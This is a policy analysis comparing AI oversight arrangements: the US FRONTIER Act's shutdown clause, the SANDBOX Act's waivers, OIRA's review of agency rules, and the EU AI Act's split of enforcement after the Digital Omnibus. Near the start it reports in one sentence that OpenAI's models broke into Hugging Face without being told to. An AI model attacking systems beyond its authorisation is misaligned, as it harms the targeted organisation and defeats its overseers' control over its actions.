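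The emergency power and its exclusivity clause were new in July. The June discussion draft from the same two sponsors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have written the Commerce testing centre into law and had it develop voluntary guidelines, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June version did too little about advanced AI. The July bill also narrowed the displacement of state law to rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk.

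Between the two versions, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Other members of Congress responded to the same attack by proposing to give the shutdown power to a different department. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes their bipartisan bill, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm". If Congress passed both bills, the outcome could depend on which was enacted first. A Homeland Security power enacted first could not be used against a frontier developer unless it referred to section 8. One enacted later might override section 8(l), and a court would have to decide whether Congress had meant it to.

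The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during testing (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Committees often rewrite bills, so anyone who relies on section 8(l) should check the latest text. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan is not a safe substitute for the July text, because it describes the clause as covering restrictions on catastrophic-risk grounds and leaves out "effect" and "in substantial part", the words that cause the trouble for the bank regulator.

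### Waivers from a White House office

The *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would displace agencies one rule at a time. A company could ask the White House science office to suspend a federal rule that stands in the way of an AI product. Waivers could cover regulations, guidance and published answers to common questions, but not statutes. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for ten years in all.

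A request would proceed as follows:

1. The science office has 14 days to pass the request to the agency that enforces the rule.
2. The agency has 90 days to approve or refuse it, and may ask for 30 more.
3. If the agency misses the deadline, the office presumes that it has no objection.
4. If the agency refuses, the company may appeal to the science office, which has 60 days to decide whether the company has met the agency's concerns.

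The director of the science office can therefore overrule the agency within the agency's own field about five and a half months after the request. The director may also propose waivers. If an agency refuses one, the director writes a statement in reply and then seems to judge whether that statement is good enough. The agency's head must still sign a written agreement with the company before any waiver takes effect. This might give a reluctant agency some leverage, though a court could treat the signature as a formality.

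The rule on silence would hurt understaffed agencies most. Suppose HUD received 40 requests in a quarter and had enough staff to assess 25. The other 15 could go through unread, so cutting HUD's budget would also reduce its authority.

The bill also replaces each agency's legal standard with a common list of risks: harm to health and safety, tangible physical harm to a consumer's property, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The list omits discrimination, so if the tenant-screening firm asked for a waiver from HUD's disparate-impact rule, HUD would have to weigh jobs and innovation against a list that mostly leaves out the harm the rule exists to prevent. Pollution of a stream would count only if it endangered someone's health or property.

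Consumers would keep their rights to sue for damages or a court order, and any law outside the waiver would still apply. A refused tenant could sue under the Fair Housing Act itself. But the agency could not fine the company for breaking the suspended rule, and few tenants have lawyers like the ones in the SafeRent case.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* defends the idea by citing Utah's programme and more than 50 countries with similar arrangements for financial services. But financial regulators normally run those programmes themselves, which weakens the comparison. The Financial Conduct Authority has run Britain's since 2016, so the people who grant the exception also know what the rule was for. The National Consumer Law Center joined a letter opposing the bill on the grounds that companies could escape federal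 law for up to a decade (NCLC's *Letter opposing S.2750 (Cruz)*). Congress had not enacted the bill as of early 2026, according to AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

### A drafting checklist

Section 8(l) could keep most of its purpose with narrower wording, such as: "Only the Secretary may order a frontier developer to stop developing a frontier model, or to stop supplying it to all customers, where imminent catastrophic risk is the sole ground. This section does not limit another agency's power over a product, a facility or a person using a model, even if the same facts would support an order by the Secretary." Under this version the FDA, the bank regulator and the EPA could all act in the test cases. The drawback is that several sector regulators, each acting lawfully, could together drive a model out of most of its market without the hearing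 that section 8 provides. Developers could still challenge each agency in court as usual, so this drawback seems worth accepting to keep the examiners involved.

A drafter of any such clause can check the following:

1. Name the ground, and provide for agencies that have several reasons. "Sole ground" leaves most cases with the sector regulator, while "substantial part" moves them to the central body.
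2. Name the party whom the clause shields from other agencies. If it covers anything with an "effect" on the developer, it also reaches orders to hospitals and banks.
3. List the powers saved by statute, such as the Fair Housing Act, the Clean Air Act and the device provisions of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.
4. Let the other agencies' powers lapse only when the central body has acted, and revive them when its order expires.
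5. Give the central body a deadline for consulting the sector regulator, which in an emergency can fall a few days after the order, and require it to publish the reply.
6. Treat an agency's silence as a refusal, or at least as no decision.
7. Try the wording on a harm just below the threshold and another just above it. If an agency can act on the smaller harm but not on the larger one, the clause needs another draft.

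## Central review of other agencies' rules: the OIRA record

A president can hold up a sector regulator's rule without a new statute or waivers of the kind the SANDBOX Act would allow. Since 1981 executive agencies have had to clear their important draft rules with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its analysts are mostly economists, lawyers and policy graduates, and they may review rules on pesticides, mortgages and heart valves in the same month. OIRA therefore provides a long record of generalists reviewing specialists' work.

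Congress set up OIRA in 1980 to review the forms that agencies make the public fill in, a job it still does, as OIRA's *Information and Regulatory Affairs* explains. President Reagan added the review of rules the following year. The present procedure comes from President Clinton's *Executive Order 12866* (1993). Clinton called the agencies "repositories of significant substantive expertise and experience" and credited OIRA with expertise in regulatory methods and in matters that affect several agencies. The order does not change the legal authority that Congress gave the agencies.

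Formally, OIRA comments on a rule and the agency makes the final decision. But the president can dismiss nearly every agency head, so agencies seldom publish rules that OIRA opposes.

### How a draft gets through

1. The agency sends OIRA a list of planned rules and marks those it considers significant. OIRA has ten working days to add others.
2. For each significant rule, the agency submits the text, the reasons for it, and an assessment of its costs and benefits.
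3. OIRA sends the draft to other agencies and White House offices, and passes their comments back.
4. OIRA has 90 days to finish. The director of OMB can add 30 days once, and the agency head can ask for more time, with no stated maximum.
5. OIRA clears the rule, usually after changes, or returns it with a written explanation.
6. If OIRA and the agency cannot agree, the president decides, or the vice president does so at the president's request.

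A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or materially harm a sector, jobs, health or the environment. It is also significant if it conflicts with another agency's plans, alters the budget for benefits or grants, or raises "novel legal or policy issues", as almost any rule on AI would.

For the largest rules, agencies must quantify costs and benefits as far as feasible and compare the rule with alternatives. The order lists reduced discrimination among the benefits to assess and requires agencies to consider benefits that are hard to quantify. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, points out that choosing the option with the greatest net benefit technically requires putting a price on everything. It argues that practice has moved in that direction since 1993, encouraged by President Obama's 2011 order.

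Specialist knowledge from outside the drafting agency comes mainly through other agencies' comments. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025) calls for all discussion between agencies about a draft to go through OIRA and stay inside the executive branch. Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, expected this to replace the comments that agencies file publicly on each other's rules. If a bank supervisor thought a housing rule rested on bad statistics, the housing department would hear about it, but a judge or a tenants' lawyer might not.

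OIRA can return a draft because the analysis is weak or because the rule conflicts with the president's priorities. Clark calls returns a last resort, and the yearly counts show none between 2017 and 2025. OIRA can get what it wants without a return, since an agency that expects one can change or withdraw the draft first.

Only the director of OMB, the head of the agency concerned or the head of another agency with a significant interest can take a dispute to the president, and nobody can sue to enforce the order's time limits. Congress can protect a rule from delay by setting a deadline in the statute. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), a case about hazardous waste tanks, a federal judge held that OMB could not use its review to delay an EPA rule past a deadline Congress had set.

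### Forty-five people and 449 reviews

OIRA has described its staff as about 45 full-time career employees. ThinkAdvisor's *This Obscure White House Office Helps Shape Tax Regulations* (2025) puts the number at about 58 full-time employees or equivalents. In 1981 the office could employ 90.

OMB conducted 449 reviews in 2025, and a review typically takes about two and a half months, according to *A note on rule reviews at OMB* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation. That is about ten reviews for each career employee, in addition to paperwork reviews. Most rules never reach OIRA. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* counts 2,441 regulations that year, and OIRA often reviews the same rule twice, as a proposal and in final form.

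The outcomes below come from the monthly figures in Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*, which draws on OIRA's own database.

| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared with changes | 486 | 325 |
| Cleared without changes | 24 | 22 |
| Withdrawn by the agency | 16 | 86 |
| Returned by OIRA | 0 | 0 |
| Other, mostly rules with a legal deadline | 28 | 16 |
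| Total | 554 | 449 |

Of the 86 withdrawals in 2025, 71 came in January, when a new president took office. There were 67 in January 2021, when the presidency also changed. Excluding January, 86% of the 2025 reviews ended in changes, close to the 88% for 2024. These percentages are weak evidence about lost expertise, because OIRA records a corrected table and a deleted chapter under the same heading.

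### Independent agencies lose their exemption

The 1993 order exempted the commissions and boards that Congress had made independent of the president, such as the FTC. Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), ended the exemption in February 2025. The agencies now covered include the FTC, the CFPB and two of the main bank regulators, according to Clark. The Federal Reserve must submit its rules on supervising financial institutions, but its monetary policy is exempt. HUD, the FDA and the EPA already submitted their significant rules to OIRA, so the main federal regulators of all four customers in the running example now do. In May 2025 OIRA completed its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia.

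Review now also covers guidance that agencies issue to the firms they regulate. If the CFPB wanted to reissue its 2022 warning to lenders about complex algorithms, it would have to tell OIRA first.

The order covers spending as well as rules. To the extent the law allows, OMB can adjust how an independent agency spends its appropriation and forbid spending on a particular activity. OMB could therefore stop an FTC study of tenant-screening software before the staff learned anything that might lead to a rule.

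By statute, the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so a commissioner might still have refused to cooperate. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the statutory restriction was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that whoever exercises this power must answer to the president. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld the same restriction.

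The ruling is formally about the FTC, but dozens of commissions have similar protections, which now appear to be "on precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, one of its governors, could stay in office while her case continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's distinct history. The Court left open how far Congress may protect lower officials from removal.

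The ruling matters for sector expertise mainly because commissioners could previously disagree with the White House in public and keep their jobs. A commissioner who disagreed about the reliability of a screening score, for example, could publish a dissent with reasons. The majority doubted that independence produces technocratic government and suggested that it often makes agencies more subservient to Congress. The same commission could allow expert dissent and still be subservient to Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party, though either would slow the agency down.

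### Faster for repeals

OIRA treats repeals differently from new rules. An October 2025 memorandum gave it 28 days to review a deregulatory action, and at most 14 if the action repeals a rule that is unlawful on its face (E&E News, *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*). In the memorandum, Clark complained that the "ossification of the regulatory process" slowed the administration's agenda (The Regulatory Review, *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process*, 2025).

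Agencies must also find ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. Officials claimed 129 deregulatory actions for every new rule in the first eight months, but they counted only significant rules as new, while counting withdrawn guidance and even lapsed regulations as repeals. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* and Government Executive's *Experts say Trump inflated his deregulation numbers* (2026) examine the accounting. Agencies are still issuing fewer new rules. The Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules, ran to 61,584 pages in 2025, the lowest total for the first year of any recent administration.

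The administration has also told agencies to skip public comment when they repeal rules that recent Supreme Court decisions make unlawful. This saves at least several months, and comment would be pointless if the rule plainly could not survive. But skipping comment also removes the stage where tenants' lawyers or toxicologists could explain what the rule had been preventing. Katie Tracy of the campaign group Public Citizen told Government Executive that subject-matter experts no longer make the decisions.

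### What researchers have measured

The closest study of how OIRA review changes rules is *Rulemaking* (2003), by GAO, Congress's auditor. It examined 85 draft rules that OIRA had reviewed in the year to June 2002, from nine health, safety and environmental agencies. OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them, most often the EPA's. Outside parties, mostly companies, had contacted OIRA about 11 of the 25, and in seven of those cases OIRA recommended something similar to what they wanted. GAO could not tell whether the contact had caused the recommendation. It also found that agencies' public files often did not clearly show what had changed.

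Because GAO's staff read the documents, they could separate substantial changes from trivial ones. They did not judge whether the 25 rules became better or worse. The 85 rules sampled also came from one year under one OIRA head, so they may not be representative.

Steinzor, Patoka and Goodwin (2011) covered far more reviews in *Behind Closed Doors at the White House*, a report for the same progressive group that objects to pricing everything. They counted 6,194 reviews and 1,080 meetings with outsiders over almost ten years. About 65% of attendees represented regulated industries and about 12% public-interest groups. OIRA changed 84% of the EPA's rules and 65% of other agencies'. It changed rules more often if outsiders had met its staff about them, but this doesn't show that lobbying worked, because controversial rules probably attract both meetings and changes.

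In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, an analysis of more than 1,500 rules, Haeder and Yackee (2015) used a statistical model that accounted more carefully for the fact that groups choose which rules to lobby on. Lobbying was still associated with changes to rules during OIRA review. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did. This is the best evidence that some people's knowledge gets into review more easily than others', but it cannot show whether that knowledge was wrong, since a trade association may well be right that a test is technically impossible.

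Review also takes time, and staffing, workload and politics can all lengthen it. Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016), in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, analysed more than 20,000 reviews and found that they lasted longer when OIRA had fewer staff or more work. Copeland (2013), in a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, found that reviews averaged 51 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Officials at eleven agencies, speaking anonymously, attributed some of the delay to worry about issuing costly or controversial rules before the 2012 election.

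There is some evidence that OIRA review helps. Ellig and Fike (2016), in *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, scored the economic analyses behind major regulations and found better ones where OIRA had played a larger part. But they measured the quality of the analysis, which is OIRA's own specialism, and a rule backed by an excellent analysis can still overlook domain knowledge, such as how landlords behave.

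None of these studies directly tested whether expertise was lost. Researchers could do so by giving specialists in the field unlabeled drafts from before and after review and asking which would protect people better at a given cost.

### Whether generalists should have the last look

Christopher DeMuth and Douglas Ginsburg, who ran OIRA one after the other under Reagan, set out the classic defence of central review in *White House Review of Agency Rulemaking* (1986). They argue that an agency succeeds by pursuing its own mission and hears mostly from people who care about that mission, so it has little reason to notice costs that fall elsewhere. The president answers to everyone, so an office that works for the president can weigh clean water against jobs and housing. On this view, specialists' knowledge is part of the problem because it comes with a specialist's priorities.

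Cass Sunstein, who led OIRA from 2009 to 2012, describes the office differently in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013). He says it largely collects knowledge scattered across the government, by circulating drafts and convening people who know something about them. In his account, costs and benefits usually matter less than technical questions from other agencies, and delays mostly occur because such questions are unresolved.

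Lisa Heinzerling, who ran the EPA's policy office in 2009 and 2010, saw the same process from the agency's side. She reports in *Inside EPA* (2014) that OIRA routinely missed its deadlines, and that its officials sometimes called the agency to ask it to request an extension. She also found it hard to tell who had made a decision or why. The two accounts are compatible, since the same six-month delay would look like a stalled rule to a junior agency official and like unanswered questions from another department to the head of OIRA.

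In *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State* (2006), Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz dispute DeMuth and Ginsburg's premise that agencies generally tend to regulate too much. They argue that industry pressure and small budgets often lead agencies to regulate too little. An office that reviews new rules but rarely asks why an agency did nothing will therefore correct overregulation but not underregulation. Delay adds to this bias because the old policy stays in force during review.

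Febrizio, Pérez and Xie report that Revesz supported extending review to independent agencies, some of which faced court challenges to their rules because they lacked expertise in regulatory analysis. He later ran OIRA, from 2023 to 2025. Extending review is sensible if OIRA supplies analysis that the agency lacks, but the case is weaker if the White House mostly uses review to enforce its priorities. The 2025 order justifies the extension by the need for presidential supervision and control.

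### One tenant-screening rule in an AI clearance office

Suppose a president gives a new AI office OIRA's powers over every draft rule that concerns AI. HUD has traced a run of rental refusals to misread Spanish references, and it drafts a rule with two parts. The first requires tenant-screening firms to test each new version of a model on 50 real references in each main language before using it, and to report any rise in errors. The second bars them from lowering anyone's score because of an eviction case that a court dismissed. HUD's housing staff added the second part because they know that some landlords file for eviction to press for late rent, then drop the case when the tenant pays.

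| Stage | Knowledge that can enter | Knowledge that can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| HUD writes the draft | Complaints, investigators' files, how landlords use court records | Ideas that HUD's own leaders reject |
| HUD estimates costs and benefits | Prices, alternatives, a check on wishful thinking | Harms that nobody has counted |
| Other agencies comment | Statistics, overlapping duties, similar faults elsewhere | Objections that stay private |
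| Outsiders meet the office | How the firms' software works | The views of tenants, who seldom attend |
| HUD and the office negotiate | Corrections to both sides' mistakes | Points that only HUD's specialists can explain |
| The public comments | Tenants' and landlords' experience | Clauses that HUD deleted before publication |

Missing data can weaken the cost-benefit case for a rule. HUD estimates that the rule would cost firms $30 million a year and prevent 20,000 wrongful refusals, each of which costs a family $1,200 in new application fees and temporary lodging. The benefits HUD could price total $24 million. The rule is still worthwhile if the benefits it could not price, such as avoiding the harm of a discriminatory refusal, are worth at least $300 per family.

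But no federal agency collects rental applications, so the 20,000 figure is an extrapolation. If the reviewer accepts only the 5,000 refusals that appear in complaints, the priced benefits fall to $6 million, and the unpriced benefits would have to be worth $4,800 per family for the rule to break even. A mortgage rule's estimated benefits would fall much less in the same review because loan-by-loan records support them. The reviewer may be right to distrust HUD's figure, but families lose the same amount whether or not their refusals are recorded.

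Comments from other agencies improve the draft. The Commerce Department's testing centre points out that 50 references are too few. With a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, a test of that size would detect an update that doubled the model's misreading rate from 4% to 8% only 37% of the time. A test with 200 references would detect it 74% of the time. The CFPB adds that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires accurate reports, and suggests a common definition of an error so that firms can run one test for both purposes. HUD accepts both points, which required little knowledge of renting.

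The review mishandles the other change. Screening firms meet the office and argue that dismissed eviction cases have nothing to do with AI. The office's engineers find that the model reads court records almost perfectly, so by their standard there is no fault. HUD's specialists could explain that a correctly read filing may show nothing about whether the tenant pays the rent, but OIRA's procedure limits discussion to a few designated officials who give the agency's agreed view. With the deadline close, HUD drops the clause to save the rest.

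The secretary of housing could take the question to the president, but a cabinet member cannot do that often and would be unlikely to do it over dismissed eviction cases. HUD would have to identify the deletion in its public files, but GAO's experience suggests that a tenants' lawyer could easily miss it.

The database would record one review, completed with changes. One change doubled the test's chance of finding the fault, and the other removed a protection. In a count of changed rules, this draft would look the same as one that only improved or only got worse.

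The benefits of review must also be weighed against the delay. Suppose 30 families a month lose a flat because one firm's model misreads references, and the firm repairs the model as soon as a test detects the fault. The original test would have prevented about 11 of those losses a month on average. Reviewing the proposal and the final rule takes five months, during which 55 more families lose a flat. The better test prevents about 22 losses a month, so it makes up for the delay after five more months. If review had left the rule unchanged, nothing would have offset those 55 losses.

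The office would also struggle with volume. If a quarter of the 2,441 regulations of 2025 had dealt with AI in some way, it would have had about 600 to review, more than OIRA handled for the whole government. That share is bound to grow as more ordinary rules on benefits, transport or medicine mention software. A staff of 30 could not know all those fields, and Bolton and his colleagues' results suggest agencies would wait longer for the office's answers.

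A narrower mandate would keep most of the benefit. The office could comment only on how to test models and on conflicts between agencies. It would have 30 days to publish its comments with the draft, after which the agency could go ahead. Under this mandate, the office would still have offered the 200 references but could not have commented on evictions. It also could not stop an agency that insisted on a badly designed test, so the courts would have to handle those cases.

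### Harms that never become a draft

OIRA's review begins when an agency submits a draft rule. If HUD's leaders decide not to regulate tenant screening, OIRA has nothing to review and no record of the decision. The ten-for-one policy makes this more likely, because staff who expect to need ten repeals may never start a draft. The fall in pages therefore cannot show which rules agencies gave up on, or whether any of them mattered.

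OIRA does have a small remedy, the prompt letter, in which it suggests a subject that deserves an agency's attention. In September 2001 it urged the FDA to finish a rule requiring food labels to show trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. The FDA issued the rule in 2003. The letter was useful, but it sped up work that the FDA's specialists had already begun. The agency had proposed the rule in 1999 and had already estimated that it would prevent thousands of deaths.

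OIRA does not review the work in which agencies usually discover harm. Clark's guidance excludes agencies' decisions in individual cases, and an ordinary investigation is not a rule. OIRA therefore does not clear a HUD charge against a landlord, a bank examination or the FDA's decision on one medical device. This protects sector regulators, but it also means that reviewers never see the loan files, the refused applicants or the patients sent home. They see an agency's description of them, written months or years later, if the agency decides to write one.

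An AI clearance office that ran its own tests would have one advantage over OIRA. If its engineers found that the March update had made the model worse at Spanish, they could tell all the regulators that same week. They would have no reason to report the dismissed eviction cases, because the model would still read those correctly.

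## How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and shares enforcement of the AI Act of 2024 with authorities in the 27 member states. Unlike OIRA, it cannot hold up a bank regulator's draft rule. Broadly, the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce the rules on uses. Short of a ban, the Act's strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A company that supplies one must, among other things, check its data for bias, test its accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible.

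The EU changed the division in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

### Who enforces what

Market surveillance authorities do most of the work at the national level. They check products on sale, such as toys and lifts, and can order sellers to withdraw them. The AI Act extends their work to software. They can see a supplier's documentation and its training and test data, but they can get source code only if they need it and other checks have not settled the matter (European Commission, *Article 74*).

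| Provision | What it covers | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Article 88 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models | The AI Office alone |
| Article 75 | Systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model, with exceptions, and AI inside the largest online platforms | The AI Office alone |
| Article 74(3) | AI in products under Annex I, Section A | The authority that already polices the product |
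| Article 74(6) | High-risk AI in banking and other financial services | The financial supervisor |
| Article 74(8) | High-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections | The data protection authority or an equally independent body |
| Article 2(2) | AI in products under Annex I, Section B | The product's own regulator, under the product's own law |
| Article 77 | Papers that authorities hold under the Act | Equality bodies and other protectors of fundamental rights may ask for them |

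Member states may choose a different authority for products or finance if they make sure that it coordinates with the usual one.

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, credit and policing.

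The AI Act applies alongside existing product law to the products in Section A of Annex I, which covers toys, lifts, medical devices and eight other kinds of product. Section B covers cars, trains and aircraft, which Article 2(2) exempts from nearly all of the AI Act. For these, the EU instead writes AI requirements into the product law, and the inspectors who know the product apply them.

A supplier can avoid the Annex III route by showing that its system does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, as credit-scoring systems normally do.

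### The four customers in Dublin

Suppose the developer sells its model in Ireland, the model still reads Spanish badly, and each of the four customers builds its own product on it.

| Deployer | High-risk? | Who enforces the AI Act | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage lender | Yes | Central Bank of Ireland | 2 December 2027 |
| Tenant-screening firm | Only if the score measures whether the applicant will pay | The authority Ireland assigns, since the firm is not a financial institution | 2 December 2027 |
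| Hospital group | Usually, if the software is a medical device | Health Products Regulatory Authority | 2 August 2028 |
| Environmental consultancy | No | Nobody, as far as high-risk duties go | Never |

**The lender.** Annex III lists credit scoring and assessing people's creditworthiness. Because the lender adapts a general-purpose model for this use, it becomes the system's provider (the Act's term for the supplier) and takes on the provider's duties. The Central Bank has the legal standard and the powers, but it lacks the loan-by-loan records of applicants' race that exist in the United States. The Omnibus lets the lender process data on ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect bias. The lender must delete the data afterwards and may not pass them on, so the examiner will probably have to rely on the lender's own test.

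Annex III covers social housing, where a public authority decides who is eligible, but has no entry for private renting. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still cover much of private renting through credit scoring. They define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for a service as well as to repay a loan, and class a credit agency's score as high-risk if a third party uses it to decide on access to housing. On that reading, the screening firm's score is high-risk if it predicts unpaid rent, but would not be if it predicted noisy parties. A landlord's reference usually covers both subjects, so the firm could change its legal position by changing what it says the score measures.

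Other laws also apply to the firm. An EU directive of 2000 forbids ethnic discrimination in housing, including the unintended kind that American agencies have stopped pursuing. Language alone may not prove such discrimination, since the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2017 case about a car loan that a single criterion such as country of birth does not establish ethnic origin. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the same court held that a credit bureau itself makes an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on its score. That ruling would make it harder for a European screening firm to argue, as SafeRent did, that only the landlord decides.

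The European Commission's draft *Essential Services* gives as an example of an exempt system a tool that translates foreign-language applications for public assistance, because the task is narrow and not decisive for eligibility. This exemption would hide the fault in the running example, where the translation drops half of an applicant's income and so is decisive for that applicant. The draft elsewhere requires suppliers to assess connected components as a whole, which might catch the tool if it fed its output into a scoring system, but would not catch a separate translation tool whose output a caseworker read.

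Hospital software comes under the AI Act through medical device law. The EU uses a test of intended purpose much like the FDA's, and most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs approval from a notified body, a private assessor authorised by a government. That requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. If a software company sells a triage product to a hospital group, one notified body can check it against both laws.

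If the hospital group builds the product itself, the product may not count as high-risk. Device law allows hospitals, on certain conditions, to make devices for their own patients without a notified body, and a device that needs no outside assessment does not seem to meet the Article 6 test. Annex III lists emergency triage, but the Commission's examples are chatbots that do not perform a clinical assessment. An in-house chatbot that does assess chest pain could therefore be covered by neither route, although a court could read Annex III to include it.

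The consultancy's use of AI to draft permit documents is not in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, and according to the European Commission's draft, that list is exhaustive. The Omnibus gives tools that score applications for public permits as an example of biased software outside the list. The Commission can add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. It could add private tenant screening to the area that covers essential services, but adding environmental permits would require a vote of the Parliament and the Council.

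The EU's law on environmental impact assessment protects expertise directly. Whether or not anyone used AI, the company proposing the mine must have competent experts prepare the report, and the permitting authority must have, or be able to call on, enough expertise to examine it.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under the AI Act, serious incidents include death, serious injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

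However, this duty applies only to high-risk systems. The provider of an AI system that controls a city's water supply must report the harm if the system poisons a river, because Annex III covers water supply. Nobody has to report under this rule if the consultancy's model understates the mine's discharge and copper reaches the stream. The developer might have to report it under a separate duty, which covers serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, but it would first have to learn of the contamination.

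For lending, the definition covers more than the Korean guidelines, which concentrate on risks to the financial system. It would include a series of loan refusals that breached discrimination law, but the lender would have to notice the pattern and report itself.

### When one company supplies both the model and the system

If the lender buys its model from a developer, the Central Bank oversees the scoring system and the AI Office oversees the model. If the Central Bank cannot proceed because the developer will not explain what changed in March, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75, and the office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The American supervisor of credit unions has no comparable option. These requests are available only for high-risk systems, so nobody could use one to ask why the model picked the mine's average flow.

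Article 75 works differently when the developer also sells the finished system. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that under the original Act, the AI Office was already responsible for such systems and had some of the powers of a market surveillance authority. The Omnibus made its authority exclusive, extended it to companies in the same group, and let the office inspect premises and impose fines. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

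Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even if one company makes everything:

- AI related to products under Annex I, such as medical devices
- AI in critical infrastructure
- AI that police, border authorities or financial institutions supply themselves
- AI for the administration of justice

The exceptions protect a good deal of sector expertise, but they produce odd results in credit scoring.

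| Who developed the model | Who supplies the scoring system | Who oversees the supplier | Who oversees the bank using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI developer | The bank | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
| An AI developer | An independent software firm | Probably the financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
| An AI developer | The same AI developer | AI Office | Financial supervisor |
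| The bank's own group | The bank | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |

A bank could buy credit-scoring software from two vendors, with the same effect on its borrowers, and the AI Office would oversee one vendor while the financial supervisor oversaw the other. The Omnibus justifies this on grounds of coherence, since the AI Office already knows the model. But the AI Office would judge a credit product without the loan files, and the supervisor with the files would have no power under the Act over the vendor that could fix the product.

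Health has a similar boundary, where a company's description of its own product decides whether a body with clinical expertise oversees it. The device regulator oversees a chatbot sold as a medical device, but if the developer disclaims any medical purpose, the chatbot is outside device law and the AI Office oversees it.

A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will act. In the earlier example, 30 families a month lost a flat because of misread references, so 120 would lose one before the office had to decide whether to act.

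Providers normally report incidents to the authority in the country where the harm happened. For systems under the AI Office, they report to the office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a provider has its European base in Dublin and its system harms tenants in Lisbon, the office informs the Irish authority, but the Omnibus contains no matching duty to inform the Portuguese one.

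The exclusivity clause is much narrower than section 8(l) of the American FRONTIER Act. It covers only "obligations under this Regulation", so other authorities keep their own laws and can use them against the same product for the same reason. A data protection authority could still pursue the screening firm, and a bank supervisor that considers a system unsafe could still tell a bank to stop using it. No judge would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the supervisor's motive.

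The AI Office also has to warn a national authority before it restricts a system in that country, and it may bring in national experts if their employer agrees. It must consult the other authorities that apply the Act "where appropriate", but the Omnibus does not say when consultation is appropriate. Information that the office collects with its new powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". This restriction may conflict with Article 77, which gives equality bodies access to documents they need for their own mandates. If an equality body wanted the office's evidence for a discrimination case, it would cite Article 77 and the company would cite the restriction, so courts may have to decide which prevails.

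### What the Omnibus changed

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

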